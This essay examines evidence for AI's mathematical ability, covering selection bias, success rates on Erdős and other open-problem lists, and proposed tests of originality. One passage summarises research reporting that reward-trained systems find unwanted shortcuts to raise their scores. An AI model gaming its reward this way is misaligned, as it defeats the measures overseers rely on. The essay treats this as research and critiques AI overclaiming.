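In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao complained about the evidence for AI's mathematical ability: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists three other problems he raised: companies often don't disclose how much they spent, they often don't disclose how much mathematicians helped, and a solution may already exist in print. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one AI solution to an Erdős problem turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

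Published papers give a very flattering picture of AI's capability because researchers seldom write about problems they failed to solve. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected 717 records of open problems from papers that used AI, and only 103 of those problems were still open. Researchers could test AI more fairly by choosing the problems beforehand and reporting every result.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom chose them as the most interesting and apparently difficult of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each model worked alone, could spend up to $300 on each problem, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

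Other lists differ mainly in who chose the problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has 82 open problems from the theoretical sciences. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, where success meant slightly improving the best known answer.

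| List | Size | Solved or improved | Share | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems labelled open (Aletheia, a DeepMind agent) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | Mathematicians |
| Erdős statements already written in Lean (AlphaProof Nexus) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Lean |
| Bloom's selection (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | 3% | Lean |
| OpenAI's October attempts | about 4,000 | 377 | 9% | Varied |
| *OpenProblemBench* (GPT-6 Astra) | 82 | about 11 | 14% | Four evaluators |
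| *OEIS Open* (Claude Opus 4.8) | 492 | 147 | 30% | Lean |
| AlphaEvolve's problems | 67 | 23 | 34% | Scoring programs |
| Random recent conjectures (three GPT models) | 200 | about 105 | 52% | Another copy of the model |

The shares run from under 1 to over 50 per cent, so no single figure gives AI's success rate in mathematics. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a success. Some accounts give 13 successes on the list of 700, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this figure includes answers the system found in existing papers. The nine statements that Nexus resolved come from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously solved.

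The 52 per cent at the bottom is the weakest result, although the problems came from a random sample. Jenne and colleagues had models rather than experts review the solutions. In the first two rounds, the reviewing models classed about 60 per cent of the counterexamples as standard ones that any specialist would try. Some were as simple as a network with a single point, which the people who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude. The work is still useful because most attempts cost only a dollar or two, but much of it is finding badly worded conjectures.

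A low success rate on a list of hard problems isn't evidence of low ability. Nobody has given Bloom's 68 problems to mathematicians under the same conditions, but specialists have failed to solve most of them for decades, so a typical mathematician would probably solve none. Some models may also have found correct arguments that they couldn't write in Lean. The budget also affects the results. Aaronson reports that OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, 50,000 times the spending limit for each of Bloom's problems. On the number sequences, spending ten times as much raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

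In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt*, the mathematician says that the leading models tend to solve many of the same problems, while human mathematicians differ much more in their approaches. The results in *OpenProblemBench* are consistent with this. The best model solved about 11 problems, and all the models together solved only 13 to 16. If different models share the same weaknesses, running more of them won't make up for those weaknesses.

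Models can't yet reliably predict which problems they will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its forecasts helped rank the problems, but the probabilities were badly wrong. Finding out how often a model succeeds therefore requires testing it on the problems.

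### Surprise depends on the observer

An AlphaZero moment requires experts to be wrong, so it depends on their expectations as well as the machine's ability. According to Kucharski, Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had looked at the 1966 Erdős problem that ChatGPT solved "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The solution surprised people partly because they had all made the same mistake. Solving a harder problem could have surprised people less if nobody had made such a mistake on it.

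People also misremember what was expected. Yudkowsky later recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol, though he may have been thinking of a different forecast. The day before the match, forecasts on two public sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, gave AlphaGo about a 65 per cent chance. Its overall victory surprised those forecasters much less than Move 37 surprised the commentators.

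People also make the opposite error, deciding afterwards that a result was never very impressive. Aaronson compares this to a shell game in which the decisive test is always whatever AI hasn't done yet. In May 2026, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* asked why many more mathematical problems weren't being solved if AI was really so close, and by October they were. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quoted Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". This is a reasonable limit to point out, but it will be useful only if people still consider it important after a model passes it.

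As experts come to expect more of AI, AlphaZero moments could become rarer even as the systems improve. A proof of another famous conjecture in 2027 might take more ability than the unit distance disproof did, yet surprise hardly anyone.

A model's judgment of novelty can differ from an expert's. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions pursued in real computer science papers. Model judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and often preferred them. Human experts preferred the papers' questions and found many of the models' questions too narrow. This is a reason for caution about the finding that TasteVal's more efficient attempts mostly combined known parts in new ways, because a model classified those attempts.

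*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 stories of surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. It argues that the same optimisation process produces both new knowledge and unwanted shortcuts, because in both cases a system tries things that people wouldn't and keeps whatever raises its score. Dharna and colleagues conclude that systems trained by reward can create knowledge, not just fill gaps in what people already know. The stories show that this happens but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising. If the thesis is right, strangeness alone isn't a sign of insight, and someone has to check what a strange idea achieves.

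### Tests that could separate the readings

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. This would be a much harder test of originality than an open problem, because the model would have to produce a new theory rather than answer a precise question.

The gap between what was known in 1911 and general relativity is large but definite. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that, in a small enough region, gravity can't be distinguished from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein completed the equations that join these ideas in November 1915. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so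 a model could check its theory against that number. The bending of starlight by the sun would provide a second check. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave about half the value his finished theory gives, so a model that just repeated the earlier argument would get it wrong.

Early versions of such models exist. D'Ambrosio and colleagues cite GPT-1900, whose training text stops at 1900, and note that people can use models like it to test whether later discoveries follow from earlier knowledge. A model's failure to reach a later discovery would be hard to interpret, because a model limited to old texts has far less to learn from and may reason badly in general.

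D'Ambrosio and colleagues instead removed one topic, such as vaccination, and kept the rest of modern knowledge. They either filtered the topic out before training or trained an existing model further without it until its knowledge of the topic faded. This keeps the model capable, but traces of the topic may leak through. They point out that forgetting Einstein would also affect lists of Nobel Prize winners, accounts of the Manhattan Project and everyday slang. A model restricted to old texts may look less original than it is, while a filtered modern model may look more original. If both approaches gave the same result, that would be much more convincing than either result alone.

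Even the wording of the question can help the model. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity tells it where to look, which Gowers would count as a hint. One famous success would also be a selected case. A better test would use dozens of discoveries made after the cutoff and count the model's false theories as well as its true ones.

Even then, the judges could not always tell immediately whether an idea was good. In Patel's *Terence Tao*, Tao says that Copernicus's sun-centred model was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one, and became more accurate only after Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. A program rewarded for accuracy would therefore have rejected Copernicus's model. Tao adds that the value of an idea depends partly on what people later do with it, so we may never be able to train an AI to recognise great ideas in the way it learns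 to solve precise problems.

Practical work, where feedback is slow, offers a different test, which researchers can run without recreating the conditions of 1911. Wiblin's review describes simulated vending machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. To test for an AlphaZero moment in one of these jobs, researchers could ask experienced owners to judge the AI's plans before anyone carries them out. They would then have to try the plans in many cafés, because one good year could be luck. If plans the owners had rejected kept doing better than the owners' own, that would be stronger evidence of general ability than an AI proving another theorem.
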